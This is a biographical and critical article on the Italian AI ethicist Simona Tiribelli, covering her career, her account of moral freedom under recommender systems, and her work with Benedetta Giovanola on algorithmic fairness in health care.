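# Simona Tiribelli: career and work in the ethics of artificial intelligence

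## Training, university posts and other roles

Simona Tiribelli is an Italian moral philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2024 she has been a tenure-track assistant professor in ethics in the Department of Political Science, Communication and International Relations at the University of Macerata, in central Italy. The university still listed her in that post in late August 2026. She is also director for AI and technology ethics at the Public Innovation Institute, a policy research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She co-founded GAIA, a company that assesses the ethical and legal risks of AI systems.

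She studies how software that profiles people and predicts what they will do affects their freedom, identity and fair treatment. She has written two monographs, *Moral Freedom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and *Identità personale e algoritmi* ("Personal identity and algorithms", 2023), and several dozen articles and chapters. Many of the articles deal with health care. Others, usually written with engineers, propose ethical frameworks for AI in areas such as cultural heritage, fashion, shop cameras and remote sensing.

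### Education

Tiribelli took all her degrees at the University of Macerata. Her 2026 *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy (October 2015), a master's in philosophical sciences (October 2017) and a doctorate (July 2021), all with honours. It also lists a diploma of excellence (November 2018) from the university's Giacomo Leopardi School, which offers selected students extra courses alongside their ordinary degree. She attended the school from 2012 to 2018.

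The Leopardi School greatly influenced her choice of subject. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence as a bridge*, a profile for the Italian business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*, De Biase recounts that she left secondary school inclined towards a science degree, though she liked the clarity of philosophy's categories. The school attracted her because it promised interdisciplinary study and time abroad, especially a summer course in applied ethics at Leuven, in Belgium. She later spent a period in Amsterdam studying how basic ethical answers hold up in complicated real cases, and her interest came to focus on digital technology.

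Tiribelli applied for a doctorate in 2016, before she had graduated, with a project on freedom of choice in the age of algorithms. "Fake news" was widely discussed that year. According to De Biase, she saw false stories as a small, visible part of a larger problem and wanted to examine the underlying algorithms that determine what people see.

Tiribelli took her doctorate in the programme "Global Studies. Justice, Rights, Politics". Her dissertation, *Moral Freedom* (2021), examines whether predictive algorithms endanger people's freedom to choose as moral agents. She lists Benedetta Giovanola and Benedetta Barbisan as supervisors on the title page; Barbisan also coordinated the programme. Tiribelli defended the thesis on 23 July 2021. She also received the title of Doctor Europaeus, an extra label for doctorates with a strong European component, such as research in another country.

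Giovanola has been important to Tiribelli's career well beyond the thesis. She is a full professor of ethics at Macerata and a regular visiting professor at Tufts University in the United States. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists books on Nietzsche, Marx, economic ethics and social justice. She had taught digital media ethics since 2015 but began publishing on digital technology only around 2020, while Tiribelli was writing a dissertation on it. From 2010 to 2014 she ran a joint programme in applied ethics between the Leopardi School, Leuven and Radboud University Nijmegen, and the Leuven course that drew Tiribelli in may well have been part of it. The two have published together steadily since 2022, and Giovanola co-wrote about a third of the works in Tiribelli's 2026 list, including the papers on fairness.

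### Research abroad

The doctorate required at least twelve months outside Italy. In 2019, Tiribelli went first to Paris Nanterre University as a visiting researcher in digital ethics. Her real aim was the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a research centre that combines engineering, design and social questions. According to De Biase, she wrote to Joi Ito, then its director, without expecting a reply, and he invited her to come. She then applied for and won a grant from Fulbright, the US government's academic exchange scheme.

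Biographies of Tiribelli give different years for her Fulbright. Muskovitz (2022), on the New York University (NYU) website, dates it to 2019. Tiribelli dates it to 2020, and her University of Macerata staff page lists both years in different entries. She probably won the award in 2019 and took it up in 2020.

At MIT she joined the Center for Civic Media, a Media Lab group concerned with media and public life. There she worked with Bermejo, Reggi and Ethan Zuckerman, the centre's director, on a study of how partisan the news coverage of COVID-19 was, posted on 3 April 2020 (Bermejo, Reggi and colleagues, 2020). They started from the observation that US media treat almost every national or international story through a partisan lens. Because President Trump had tried to play down the effects of the disease, one might expect right-wing outlets to give it less attention than outlets popular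 with the centre and centre-left.

To test this they used Media Cloud, an open-source tool for searching and counting news stories, which the MIT centre ran with the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Price (2020), in *Analysis From Media Cloud*, reproduces the method. The researchers took five groups of US news sources (left, centre-left, centre, centre-right and right) from earlier research by Yochai Benkler and others. Benkler's team had sorted the sources by their readers' behaviour, counting an outlet as right-wing if the people who shared its stories on Twitter during the 2016 election also tended to share Donald Trump's posts. The researchers then searched each group for "coronavirus OR COVID OR wuhan" between 1 January and 25 March 2020 and compared the results. The study's title indicates that they also compared the United States with other nations.

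The design has two limits. Counting stories measures attention, not stance, so an outlet that covered the virus every day to play it down would score as high as one that warned about it. The labels also describe audiences as they were four years earlier, not what editors were doing in 2020. The study is unusual for Tiribelli, who has mostly published philosophical argument, and she leaves it out of the selected publications in her 2026 CV. It used quantitative methods to approach a problem she had named in 2016, the sorting of information along political lines.

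Her third stay abroad came after her doctorate. In 2023 she was a visiting scholar at the Center for Bioethics in NYU's School of Global Public Health, where she worked on the ethics of AI for public health. The University of Macerata's staff page still lists this among her current positions. The entry looks out of date, because Tiribelli dates the visit to 2023 and the University of Vigo, in a biography for a European network on digitalisation, refers to it as a past position.

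### Posts at Macerata

Tiribelli has held three posts at Macerata since 2020. In December 2020, more than six months before she defended her thesis, she became a postdoctoral researcher on a project about ethics and new technologies for containing COVID-19 in the Marche, the region around Macerata. She left the two-year fellowship after fourteen months, in February 2022, to become a junior assistant professor on a three-year contract. She left that contract early too, when her tenure-track post began in November 2024.

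In Italy, "assistant professor" can refer to two different posts. The junior one, called RTD-a, is a fixed-term research and teaching contract with no promise of a permanent job. Universities often fund these contracts from a particular project. Tiribelli's was funded by ESAI, a project on ethical and sustainable digital tools for the health of vulnerable people, and Giovanola was its principal investigator and scientific supervisor. The tenure-track post is also fixed-term, but it can lead to a permanent associate professorship after a positive evaluation.

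Promotion also depends on the national scientific habilitation, a certificate from the Italian Ministry of University and Research that a scholar's work is good enough for a given rank. A scholar who has one still needs a university to appoint them. Tiribelli obtained the habilitation for associate professor of ethics in 2023, while she was still in the junior post, so only the university's own evaluation remains.

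For her teaching, Tiribelli lists graduate courses on the ethics of artificial intelligence and on global justice and technology, and undergraduate courses in communication ethics, applied ethics and the principles of ethics and technology of AI. Some of these are "labs", shorter practical courses attended by students from several degree programmes. She also sits on the faculty board of the doctoral programme in Politics, Society, Technology.

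### Funded projects

Grants fund much of the work at Macerata, and Tiribelli has taken part in at least five large ones. The sums below are the contributions to the projects, as listed in Giovanola's CV.

| Project | Subject | Funder and sum | Term | Tiribelli's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINITIALISE | Fundamental rights in e-health services | European Union, about €899,000 | 2021–2024 | Key person |
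| ESAI | Ethical and sustainable AI for the health of vulnerable people | Italian ministry, over €100,000 | 2022–2024 | Project of her junior post |
| Jean Monnet Chair EDIT | Ethics for an inclusive digital Europe | European Union, €50,000 | 2022–2025 | Key person |
| ThAI-MIA | Quantum-classical AI for medical images | Italian ministry | 24 months from 2023 | Head of the Macerata unit |
| EthicAI4CARE | Training in ethics for health-care AI | European Union, €400,000 | 2024–2027 | Member of the Macerata team |

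A Jean Monnet Chair is a European Union grant for university teaching on European subjects. Giovanola held this one, on digital ethics and EU values, and Tiribelli was among its named staff. The University of Macerata's web page still lists Tiribelli as a key person of the chair, but its three years are over. The university's *Supervisor Profile* of Giovanola, for fellowship applicants in 2026, describes the chair as one she formerly held.

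The University of Florence coordinates ThAI-MIA ("Trustworthy hybrid quantum-classical Artificial Intelligence for Medical Image Analysis"). The project analyses medical images with hybrid systems, which split the work between an ordinary computer and a quantum processor. It is the only one of the five projects in which Tiribelli rather than Giovanola leads the Macerata side; Giovanola is a member. Tiribelli has since co-written papers with Filippo Caruso and one of Giovanola's doctoral students on the security risks of classical and hybrid AI and on the sustainability of quantum computing. She is also a senior member of the Quantum and AI Lab at Luiss, a university in Rome.

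Of the five projects, EthicAI4CARE is the largest still running. It aims to create a training framework that teaches digital skills and ethical decision-making for AI in health care, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Mahsa Shabani joins EthicAI4CARE project* (2025). Giovanola coordinates seven partners, including the universities of Helsinki, Ghent, Porto and Amsterdam and Tallinn University of Technology. The project's method is "ethics by design", which means building ethical requirements into a system during development. The EthicAI4CARE programme for a project meeting in Macerata in May 2025 lists Giovanola and Tiribelli as joint presenters of the framework. The partners also plan a self-assessment tool that developers or hospitals could use to check a system.

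Giovanola's group has since won a bigger grant, of about €2.3 million, for JustHealth, a network of eight doctoral fellowships that aims to build a "decolonized" framework of ethics and governance for health-care AI. Contracts were due to start in September 2026. The call for applicants, the University of Macerata's *JustHealth*, lists Giovanola and the constitutional lawyer Simone Calzolaio as the supervisors of the two Macerata students. But Tiribelli had published on the network's theme with Sabelo Mhlambi by 2023, and one of the Macerata students is due to spend two months in 2029 at PathCheck, the foundation behind her American institute.

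### Roles outside the university

In November 2021, Tiribelli became director for AI and technology ethics at the American institute then called the Institute for Technology and Global Health and now called the Public Innovation Institute. It is the research and policy arm of the PathCheck Foundation, an organisation that came out of the MIT Media Lab and works on technology and global health. She has also taught two undergraduate courses in the institute's summer programme, "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" and "Technology & Society".

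Accounts of the role differ. De Biase describes her as director of the whole research centre, but Tiribelli describes herself only as its director for ethics, and ANIMA 2024, an academic workshop, introduced her the same way. Her own description is more reliable, because the English text of De Biase's profile is a machine translation that switches between "he" and "she" for her and could easily have lost a qualifier. De Biase also describes her as advising the European Commission. Neither of her CVs mentions this, though both are short.

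Through the institute, she worked for a focus group set up by two United Nations agencies, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications. The group was developing common ways of evaluating AI for health, and one of its topics was AI for outbreaks, the use of AI against epidemics. Tiribelli's older *Curriculum Vitae* describes her as responsible for the ethics chapter of that work, as does *Simona Tiribelli*, a contributor note in the philosophy journal Argumenta. Her postdoctoral project at Macerata in the same period also concerned epidemics and technology.

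GAIA, a university spin-off founded in July 2023, assesses the ethical and legal risks of AI systems. Giovanola is its president, and Tiribelli is a co-founder and partner. The company started with about €190,000 from an Italian government fund for new businesses in the Apennines, and in 2024 it won a similar sum from the Marche region to develop services and products. Tiribelli therefore has a commercial as well as an academic interest in how companies carry out ethical assessment.

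She joined the editorial side of the *Journal of Responsible Technology* in 2023 and is its associate editor for AI ethics. She also reviews for journals such as *Philosophy & Technology* and *AI & Society*, and sits on the executive committee of the Italian society for moral philosophy. In 2023 a paper she wrote with Giovanola and three others, on an ethical framework for AI in cultural heritage, received an honourable mention for best paper at an ethics conference of the IEEE, the international engineers' association.

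### The principles of AI ethics

Nearly all of these roles involve AI ethics principles, short lists of values meant to guide how people design and use AI systems. Companies, governments and researchers published dozens of such lists in the late 2010s. In 2019 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, whose article Tiribelli cites in her dissertation, compared several of the best-known lists and found that they largely reduced to five principles. Four come from bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect for autonomy (let patients make their own informed decisions), non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Floridi and Cowls added explicability, which requires that people be able to understand how a system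 works and to hold someone responsible for it. A doctor can usually give reasons for a decision, whereas the workings of a machine-learning system may be opaque even to its makers. Brent Mittelstadt criticised the borrowing from bioethics in 2019, arguing that medicine has a common aim in the patient's health, a long professional tradition and legal means of enforcing its duties, and that AI development has none of these to the same degree. The principles are also very general. *Trustworthy AI in healthcare*, from the Catalan research institution ICREA, lists avoiding harm, maximising benefit, preventing discrimination and being transparent as agreed requirements, but notes that they are still difficult to define precisely. The list omits autonomy, which EthicAI4CARE's *Project activities* includes along with dignity, transparency and fairness. Two developers can both endorse autonomy and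 still build very different systems if one takes it to mean a consent form and the other a real range of choices.

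## Moral freedom, recommender systems and manipulation

In her doctoral dissertation, Tiribelli argues that software that predicts people's behaviour can stop them living by their own values. The dissertation became her first book, *Moral Freedom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and she restated its thesis in *Libertà morale e intelligenza artificiale* (2024). She wanted to give philosophical content to existing AI ethics principles about free choice, such as autonomy, rather than add a new principle.

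### Moral freedom and its preconditions

Tiribelli uses "moral freedom" to mean the freedom to choose and act on values and reasons that one can endorse as one's own. It concerns how people come by the values behind their choices and so, over time, become a particular sort of person. She calls the result a person's moral identity. Moral freedom differs from free will, which concerns whether human choices are free at all or whether earlier causes settle them, and from political freedom, which concerns whether people can vote, worship or associate without punishment.

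The central notion is authorship. A person is the moral author of a choice if they have considered the reason for it and approved that reason as their motive. Tiribelli calls this approval "reflective endorsement". Her example is a married person who feels drawn to someone else but stays faithful because of a promise. The attraction is a fact about that person, but only the promise is part of their moral identity, because it is the only one of the two they endorse.

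She names two preconditions of free choice, which are necessary but do not guarantee it. Both come from the debate on free will, where philosophers commonly require that a person could have done otherwise and that the choice was under her control. Tiribelli makes each more specific:

- Morally heterogeneous options: the available options must reflect different values. A choice among ten brands of running shoe would not be enough. People need to meet other ways of living in order to form their own idea of the good and test it.
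- Moral autonomy: the person must be able to endorse one of those options reflectively. Tiribelli does not picture someone reasoning alone, since other people supply most of the values that anyone can choose from. Her term is "relational self-determination".

She also borrows an idea from the political philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini, who hold that a constraint still limits freedom when it is justified. A lockdown, for example, restricts freedom even if it saves lives. Tiribelli therefore divides interferences into "moral" ones, which take account of a person's interests and values, and "immoral" ones, which rest on error or injustice. The labels are confusing because a "moral" interference can still do harm. She wants people to justify and regulate moral interferences and eliminate immoral ones.

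### How profiling narrows the options

Tiribelli starts by treating every piece of information as a possible option, because computers now record so much of life as data. A news story, a suggested friend or a job advertisement carries values and can become a reason to act. Whoever controls the flow of information therefore controls the options people choose from.

Profiling software infers what a person is like by comparing her data with other people's. Filtering software then uses the profile to select what she sees. Companies usually set these systems to pursue the company's own goals, such as getting more clicks, and the software keeps whatever correlations help to reach them. Technology companies defend the practice by arguing that nobody can read everything and that the software picks what the user would have picked anyway.

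Tiribelli replies that both accurate and inaccurate profiles cause problems. If the profile is accurate, the user sees people and opinions much like her own, in what Eli Pariser called a "filter bubble" and Cass Sunstein an "echo chamber". She may like everything she sees, but she no longer meets values against which she could test her own. If the profile is wrong, she may lose a real opportunity. For example, a bank might refuse her a loan because many of her online friends have poor credit, and she would not know why and would have little chance of contesting the decision. Cruder, less personal profiles would therefore not solve the problem, because they would replace the filter bubble with errors of this kind.

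### How a recommendation can bypass endorsement

People who are given a narrow range of options can still refuse them. Tiribelli writes that someone who grows up in a racist family is more likely to become racist but can reject the family's views. She calls this kind of limit a "soft constraint".

Tiribelli thinks recommender systems can impose a hard constraint on moral freedom. These systems predict what a user will want or need, choose what to show her, and learn from each response which of her features most reliably influence her behaviour. Tiribelli gives the example of someone who searches for how people with cancer feel and whose phone records visits to a hospital. The software infers that she is ill and, because it is designed to get clicks, starts to show her distressing pictures of patients in treatment, or material on the right to refuse care, on all her devices. She had always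 opposed giving up treatment, but fear overwhelms her and she stops treatment. On Tiribelli's account, that option caused the patient's behaviour without her ever endorsing it as a motive.

Tiribelli rejects the common description of recommendations as "nudges". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use that word for changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards their own long-term good and leave every option open. A recommender system may hide options, and it usually serves a third party's short-term goal. She calls the strongest cases "pushes".

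### Algorithmic predeterminism

Tiribelli uses the term "algorithmic predeterminism" for the combined threat that algorithms settle in advance what a person can choose and become. A system can help make a prediction come true even if it was wrong at first. For example, if the system wrongly marks someone as a fan of crime series, shows her little else and does the same to her friends, she will probably end up watching crime series.

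Her most persuasive example concerns anorexia. A woman in recovery has decided to stop counting calories and looking at pictures of thin models. Her searches on the subject mark her as interested in losing weight, which is all a seller of diet products needs to know. Her profile leaves out her wish to recover because it does not help to sell anything. She then receives diet advertisements and perhaps, a few clicks later, links to groups that encourage the illness, although nobody intended to harm her.

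Tiribelli concedes that algorithms may differ from upbringing mainly in degree when they only shape the options people see. They differ from parents, neighbours and television in their use of prediction. *Oltre la privacy informazionale* ("Beyond informational privacy", 2022) answers the objection that a partisan television channel also narrows what its viewers see. Tiribelli argues that a channel broadcasts the same thing to everyone, whereas an algorithm can work out what will move one particular person and send it to her. She adds that it would be very hard to exclude the unexpected so systematically offline.

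Tiribelli treats loss of privacy as a separate harm and starts from two accounts of privacy. Luciano Floridi holds that personal data are part of the person, so that "my data" is more like "my hand" than "my car". The legal scholar Neil Richards defends "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read and think unobserved while one's ideas are still forming. Tiribelli accepts both accounts but thinks they are incomplete, because software could keep everything about the woman with anorexia confidential and still use what it had inferred to steer her. She therefore proposes a third layer, "moral privacy", to protect the two preconditions of free choice. In a summary of the book, she describes the underlying wrong in Kantian terms: the systems fail to respect people as "decisional end-setters", or beings who set their own goals.

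### Identity and the three design criteria

The 2022 article, published in the Italian journal *Itinerari*, focuses on personal identity, a subject Tiribelli returned to a year later in her book *Identità personale e algoritmi*. In the article, she argues that algorithms affect identity in two ways. Profiling governs how others see a person, and so whether that person gets a mortgage or a job offer. Filtering governs how people see the world and even themselves. The two processes affect each other, because people's responses to what they see are added to their profiles.

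She also explains why data protection law is a weak defence. European law gives special protection to health data, but a company can target depressed people without recording a diagnosis. It can create a group of "sad people" from the time they spend online and the posts they look at. Tiribelli doubts that anyone can stop software from drawing such inferences, so she would regulate what companies do with them. She proposes three criteria for designers.

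| Criterion | What the designer must do | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Show users, in language they understand, how the system has profiled them and why, and let them correct the profile or suspend its use | Range of options |
| Heterogeneity | Keep enough different values, people and opinions in what users see | Range of options |
| Confidentiality | Keep sensitive inferences from serving third-party goals, and let users block or delete them | Autonomy |

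She cites Gobo as evidence that designers can meet the first two. Gobo, an experimental social media and news reader from the MIT Center for Civic Media, which she had joined in 2020, showed users how it classified them and gave them some control over the filters.

Confidentiality is harder to protect. Tiribelli wants developers to train a system to recognise which of its inferences are sensitive, such as those about trauma or mental health, and then to ask users what to do with them. But a system that flags these inferences also compiles a list of them that an unscrupulous advertiser would want. The safeguard would depend on someone outside the company being able to check how the company uses that list.

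### A health recommender for older people

In a 2023 article in *Argumenta* and a 2024 paper with the computer scientist Davide Calvaresi, Tiribelli applied her ideas about autonomy to health recommender systems, which suggest exercise, meals or treatment. Both papers concern "active ageing", the attempt to keep older people healthy and socially involved. In both she argues that designers need a fuller definition of autonomy before they can build systems that respect it.

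An app for a woman of 78 with mild heart disease might record her steps, sleep and purchases, compare her with similar users, and suggest a daily walk, low-salt recipes and a time for her tablets. If she agreed to all this when she installed it, then on a thin view of autonomy the designers have done what they should.

Tiribelli's preconditions require more. The app might recommend solitary walks because women like her tend to accept them, but she might care more about singing in a choir or cooking traditional food for her grandchildren. Heterogeneity would require suggestions that reflect several ideas of a good old age, including some that lower her blood pressure less. Intelligibility would let her discover that the app has labelled her "poorly motivated" and tell it that she skips the walk because she is afraid of falling. The app could then suggest a walking group. Her circumstances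 also matter, because a suggestion she cannot afford or cannot follow without help adds nothing to her real options.

Confidentiality would allow the app to use her heart condition to plan walks that she wants, but not to infer from her searches that she fears dementia and use that fear to sell her supplements. A frightening message that gets her to take her tablets is a difficult case. It serves her health, and perhaps her own long-term aim, but it works the same way as the pictures in the cancer example. Tiribelli's account gives a reason against sending the message unless the woman has agreed to that sort of pressure beforehand, though a doctor who puts the woman's health first might well send it.

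### From freedom of choice to manipulation

Most writers on this subject discuss manipulation or privacy, and Tiribelli (2023), in *Who Decides What Online and Beyond*, criticises them for neglecting freedom of choice itself. In an influential 2019 article, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. A drug company that secretly targets depressed people, a case like one Tiribelli mentions, fits that definition. The cancer example fits less well, because nobody wanted the patient to give up treatment, but algorithmic predeterminism covers unintended effects as well as deliberate ones.

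She has since written directly about manipulation. In 2025 she published a systematic review of persuasion technologies and a paper on explainability as a safeguard against manipulative AI, followed in 2026 by a chapter on deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, video or sound. Her work on explainability builds on her earlier interest in intelligibility, which she had linked to the European Union's principle that AI systems should be explicable. Explainability should work best against influence that depends on being hidden. A man who learns that he is seeing an advertisement because software has classified him as lonely can discount it. It should help less with fear, since knowing why a frightening picture appeared does not make it less frightening. An explanation of why a video reached someone also does not show whether it is fake.

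### Does the argument hold?

The claim about narrowed options is weaker than it looks. Tiribelli accepts that algorithms could greatly increase the number of people and opinions that users encounter. Nobody can read an unfiltered internet, so the fair comparison is between a feed and a newspaper, a television channel or a village. Two works cited in her footnotes also count against the claim. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues reviewed the research on filter bubbles in 2016 and found little evidence to justify worry about them. Möller and colleagues (2018) tested several recommender systems on articles from a Dutch newspaper and found the results about as diverse as the choices of human editors. Neither refutes her, because a feed can cover many topics from a single moral outlook. But she needs evidence about moral diversity, which her examples do not provide.

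There is better evidence that the order of a feed changes attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-day experiment on the social network X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in participants' feeds. This shifted feelings towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. The participants did not choose this effect, but it looks like a soft constraint.

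Her reply about television relies on the power of individual profiling, which a much larger study tested. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results are a reason to worry about AI's effect on public opinion, but they suggest that profiling may not be the main danger. They don't resolve Tiribelli's hardest cases, since the study measured political opinions and did not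 target people who were ill or frightened.

Her account of suspended endorsement also needs more psychology than she gives it. She says that recommendations can trigger instinctive "primary" emotions, which can switch off reflection. Her list includes joy and interest as well as fear and anger. If interest is enough, then almost every successful recommendation bypasses endorsement, including one for a good book. The cancer example has a further problem, because people usually give up treatment over days or weeks and talk to doctors and relatives along the way. A picture on a phone might start that process, but it is hard to see how it could determine the result by itself. Repeated exposure, which the anorexia case illustrates better, is a more plausible threat.

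"Authentic" choice is not a workable standard if it requires someone to check whether a person's values are truly their own. Everyone gets their values from somewhere, as Tiribelli's relational view implies, and she does not say how much moral variety is enough. Her design criteria mostly avoid the problem, because a regulator does not need to judge whether users' values are their own to check whether they can see and correct their profiles.

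The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a rival account that needs no such notion. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Tiribelli objects that this makes the individual the sole author of her life. That is unfair to Raz, who writes of a "part" author and thinks people's options depend heavily on their society.

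Tiribelli and Raz differ more over the value of bad options. Tiribelli holds that a world with moral freedom is always better than one without it, even when people use it badly. Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue something worthwhile. If a platform removed every page that promotes anorexia, Raz could say that its users had lost nothing of value. Tiribelli would still consider the removal an interference that the platform had to justify to its users, though in this case it could easily do so. Raz's view is easier to apply to harmful content, but Tiribelli's better explains what is wrong with a feed full of pleasant, worthwhile things that never gives its user a reason to change her mind.

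## Fairness and health care

In addition to her work on moral freedom, which concerns how software affects a person's choices, Tiribelli studies how software should treat people fairly when it helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a place in a treatment programme. She and Benedetta Giovanola set out their account of fairness in two 2022 papers, *Weapons of moral construction?*, on algorithmic decisions in general, and *Beyond bias and discrimination*, on health care. Scopus listed 114 citations of *Beyond bias and discrimination* by January 2026.

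### Fairness as the absence of bias

Giovanola and Tiribelli oppose a view they find in most of the technical literature. On this view, an algorithm is unfair when it discriminates, and it discriminates because of bias, so engineers can make it fair by finding and removing the bias. Their main source for the medical version of this view is a 2018 article by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues, which sorts biases by whether they arise in a model's design, its training data, how clinicians use it or how patients respond to it. For example, a model may be less accurate at identifying melanoma on dark skin, or clinicians may start to ignore alerts that are often wrong for one group of patients.

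Rajkomar's team also gives three standards for checking the result:

- Equal outcomes: patients in different groups benefit equally from the model.
- Equal performance: the model is equally accurate for each group.
- Equal allocation: the model assigns resources to each group at the same rate.

A model can rarely meet all such standards at once. The philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, explain that even different measures of accuracy conflict when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose it affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, with 1,000 people in each. A test finds 80% of the ill people in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in both groups really are ill. In the first group it flags 200 people, of whom 40 are healthy, so false alarms affect 5% of the 800 healthy people. In the second it flags 100, of whom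 20 are healthy, so false alarms affect only 2.2% of the 900 healthy people. Engineers can't make all three rates equal unless the disease is equally common in both groups or the test gives no false alarms. Someone therefore has to make an ethical judgment about which error matters most.

Giovanola and Tiribelli also criticise removing race and gender from the data. These traits can matter in medicine, since a drug may work differently in men and women. Removing them also leaves other data that carry much the same information. For example, an insurer's software might treat smoking as a neutral sign that people have chosen to run up medical costs, and so raise smokers' premiums or put them last in the queue for subsidised care. But smoking is especially common among poor Americans, who already have the worst access to treatment.

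The view Giovanola and Tiribelli criticize is broader than they suggest. Rajkomar's list of biases includes "agency bias", which arises when disadvantaged groups have no say in how a model is developed and evaluated, and "informed mistrust", when patients avoid care because of past mistreatment. Removing every bias on the list would achieve much of what Giovanola and Tiribelli ask for. Their criticism applies better to ordinary research practice. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies and found that 93% measured fairness by comparing groups, usually on the model's accuracy for each. Only 4% used "individual fairness", which requires similar results for similar patients. Liu and colleagues themselves define AI fairness as the absence of AI bias.

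### Respect and the three components

Giovanola and Tiribelli begin by arguing that discrimination is wrong because it denies someone's equal standing as a person. It violates what Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", which everyone is owed regardless of character or achievement. Ian Carter adds that this sort of respect means treating people as "opaque", without inspecting their merits and faults.

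Following Robert Noggle, they argue that people are also owed a second kind of respect, as particular individuals with their own attachments, goals and commitments. Two women of 80 with the same illness have equal worth, but one may want above all to stay in her own home and the other may dread being alone. A hospital that gave both the same care package would respect them as persons but overlook them as individuals. The two kinds of respect can conflict, because the first requires the hospital to ignore personal details that the second requires it to learn.

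From this double basis, Giovanola and Tiribelli derive three components of fairness.

**Fair equality of opportunity** is the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that a person's social position should not determine her access to opportunities, and that she needs a real chance to use them as well as a legal right to them. For example, a programme open to everyone is of little use to an old man who can't fill in its online application form.

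**The equal right to justification** comes from Rainer Forst, who holds that a relationship should exist only if it can be justified to the people in it. For an algorithm, this means that a patient can ask what information the software used about her and why it led to a particular profile, and can then contest the result. Designers have to give her an explanation she can follow, but they do not have to publish all their code. Tiribelli asks for similar intelligibility in recommender systems.

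**Fair equality of relationship** concerns how people relate to one another. It draws on the idea, associated with Elizabeth Anderson, that in a just society people treat each other as equals, whatever they own. Anderson mainly criticized "luck egalitarianism", the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. Under that view, society could leave the smoker without help. It would also mark her as a less valuable citizen, which would wrong her even if someone else paid her bills.

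The health-care paper's list keeps the first two components but replaces fair equality of relationship with Rawls's "difference principle", which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. The change suits a field where people compete for scarce treatment, and the paper still discusses equal relationships when it explains the right to justification. However, it is unclear which list is final.

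### The hospital algorithm

The main example in the health-care paper comes from a study that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. US hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. The software predicted each patient's medical costs from past insurance claims and used the prediction as a measure of need. It did not use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients found it harder to get care, so the software scored them as less needy. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Ranking patients by illness would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from about 18% to 47%.

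Giovanola and Tiribelli at one point blame racial bias in the dataset, but the fault lay in the choice of what to predict and would have arisen even if the spending records were accurate. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Removing bias therefore achieved a great deal in this case, even though the case is meant to show the limits of doing so.

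A chronic illness would still appear in the records only after a doctor had diagnosed it, so someone who could never get an appointment would look healthy. Fair equality of opportunity would require the hospital to look for such people and help them take part, perhaps by providing transport or letting them apply by telephone. Among equally ill patients, the difference principle would give priority to those with the least money and support.

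The right to justification would let a patient learn that the software had treated her low spending as a sign of good health. She could reply that she had spent little because no doctor would see her. Enough such replies might have exposed the fault before outside researchers did, although patients would first have had to know that the score existed. What fair equality of relationship would add is less clear. It could plausibly require that patients from neglected groups help decide what the software should predict, so that they take part as equals rather than merely receive a corrected score.

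To put the first component into practice, Giovanola and Tiribelli would keep traits such as age, race and gender in the data and use them to identify who might need extra help. The patient would get that help only if she "explicitly" asked for it, because an older person may resent being treated as vulnerable when she is not. This requirement protects people from unwanted labels, but it works badly for patients who distrust the hospital or don't know what to ask for. Giovanola and Tiribelli partly acknowledge this problem by also letting the software offer help where it has "properly recognised" a need. They also suggest collecting more sensitive information, including about mental health, which Tiribelli elsewhere worries companies will exploit.

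### A rival view: judge the final decision

Grote and Keeling also deny that equal error rates are enough for fairness, but they would judge the final decision rather than the algorithm's. The algorithm's decision might be a risk score, and the final decision the diagnosis a clinician makes after seeing it. In their view, a patient has a complaint about fairness only if the final decision is unfair. They therefore defend "affirmative algorithms", which work better for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones, so long as the clinician and the algorithm together reach fair decisions.

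Grote and Keeling use the example of knee pain. Doctors grade arthritis from X-rays with a scale that researchers developed decades ago on White British patients. Black Americans often report more pain than this grade would predict, and doctors may then offer them painkillers when they need surgery. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from a more diverse group, about 20% of them Black, to predict the pain that patients themselves reported. In their 2021 paper, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the model for 43%. Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that the model is less accurate for White patients, though they say this worry is speculative. A doctor could then rely more on the model for some patients and more on her own judgement for others.

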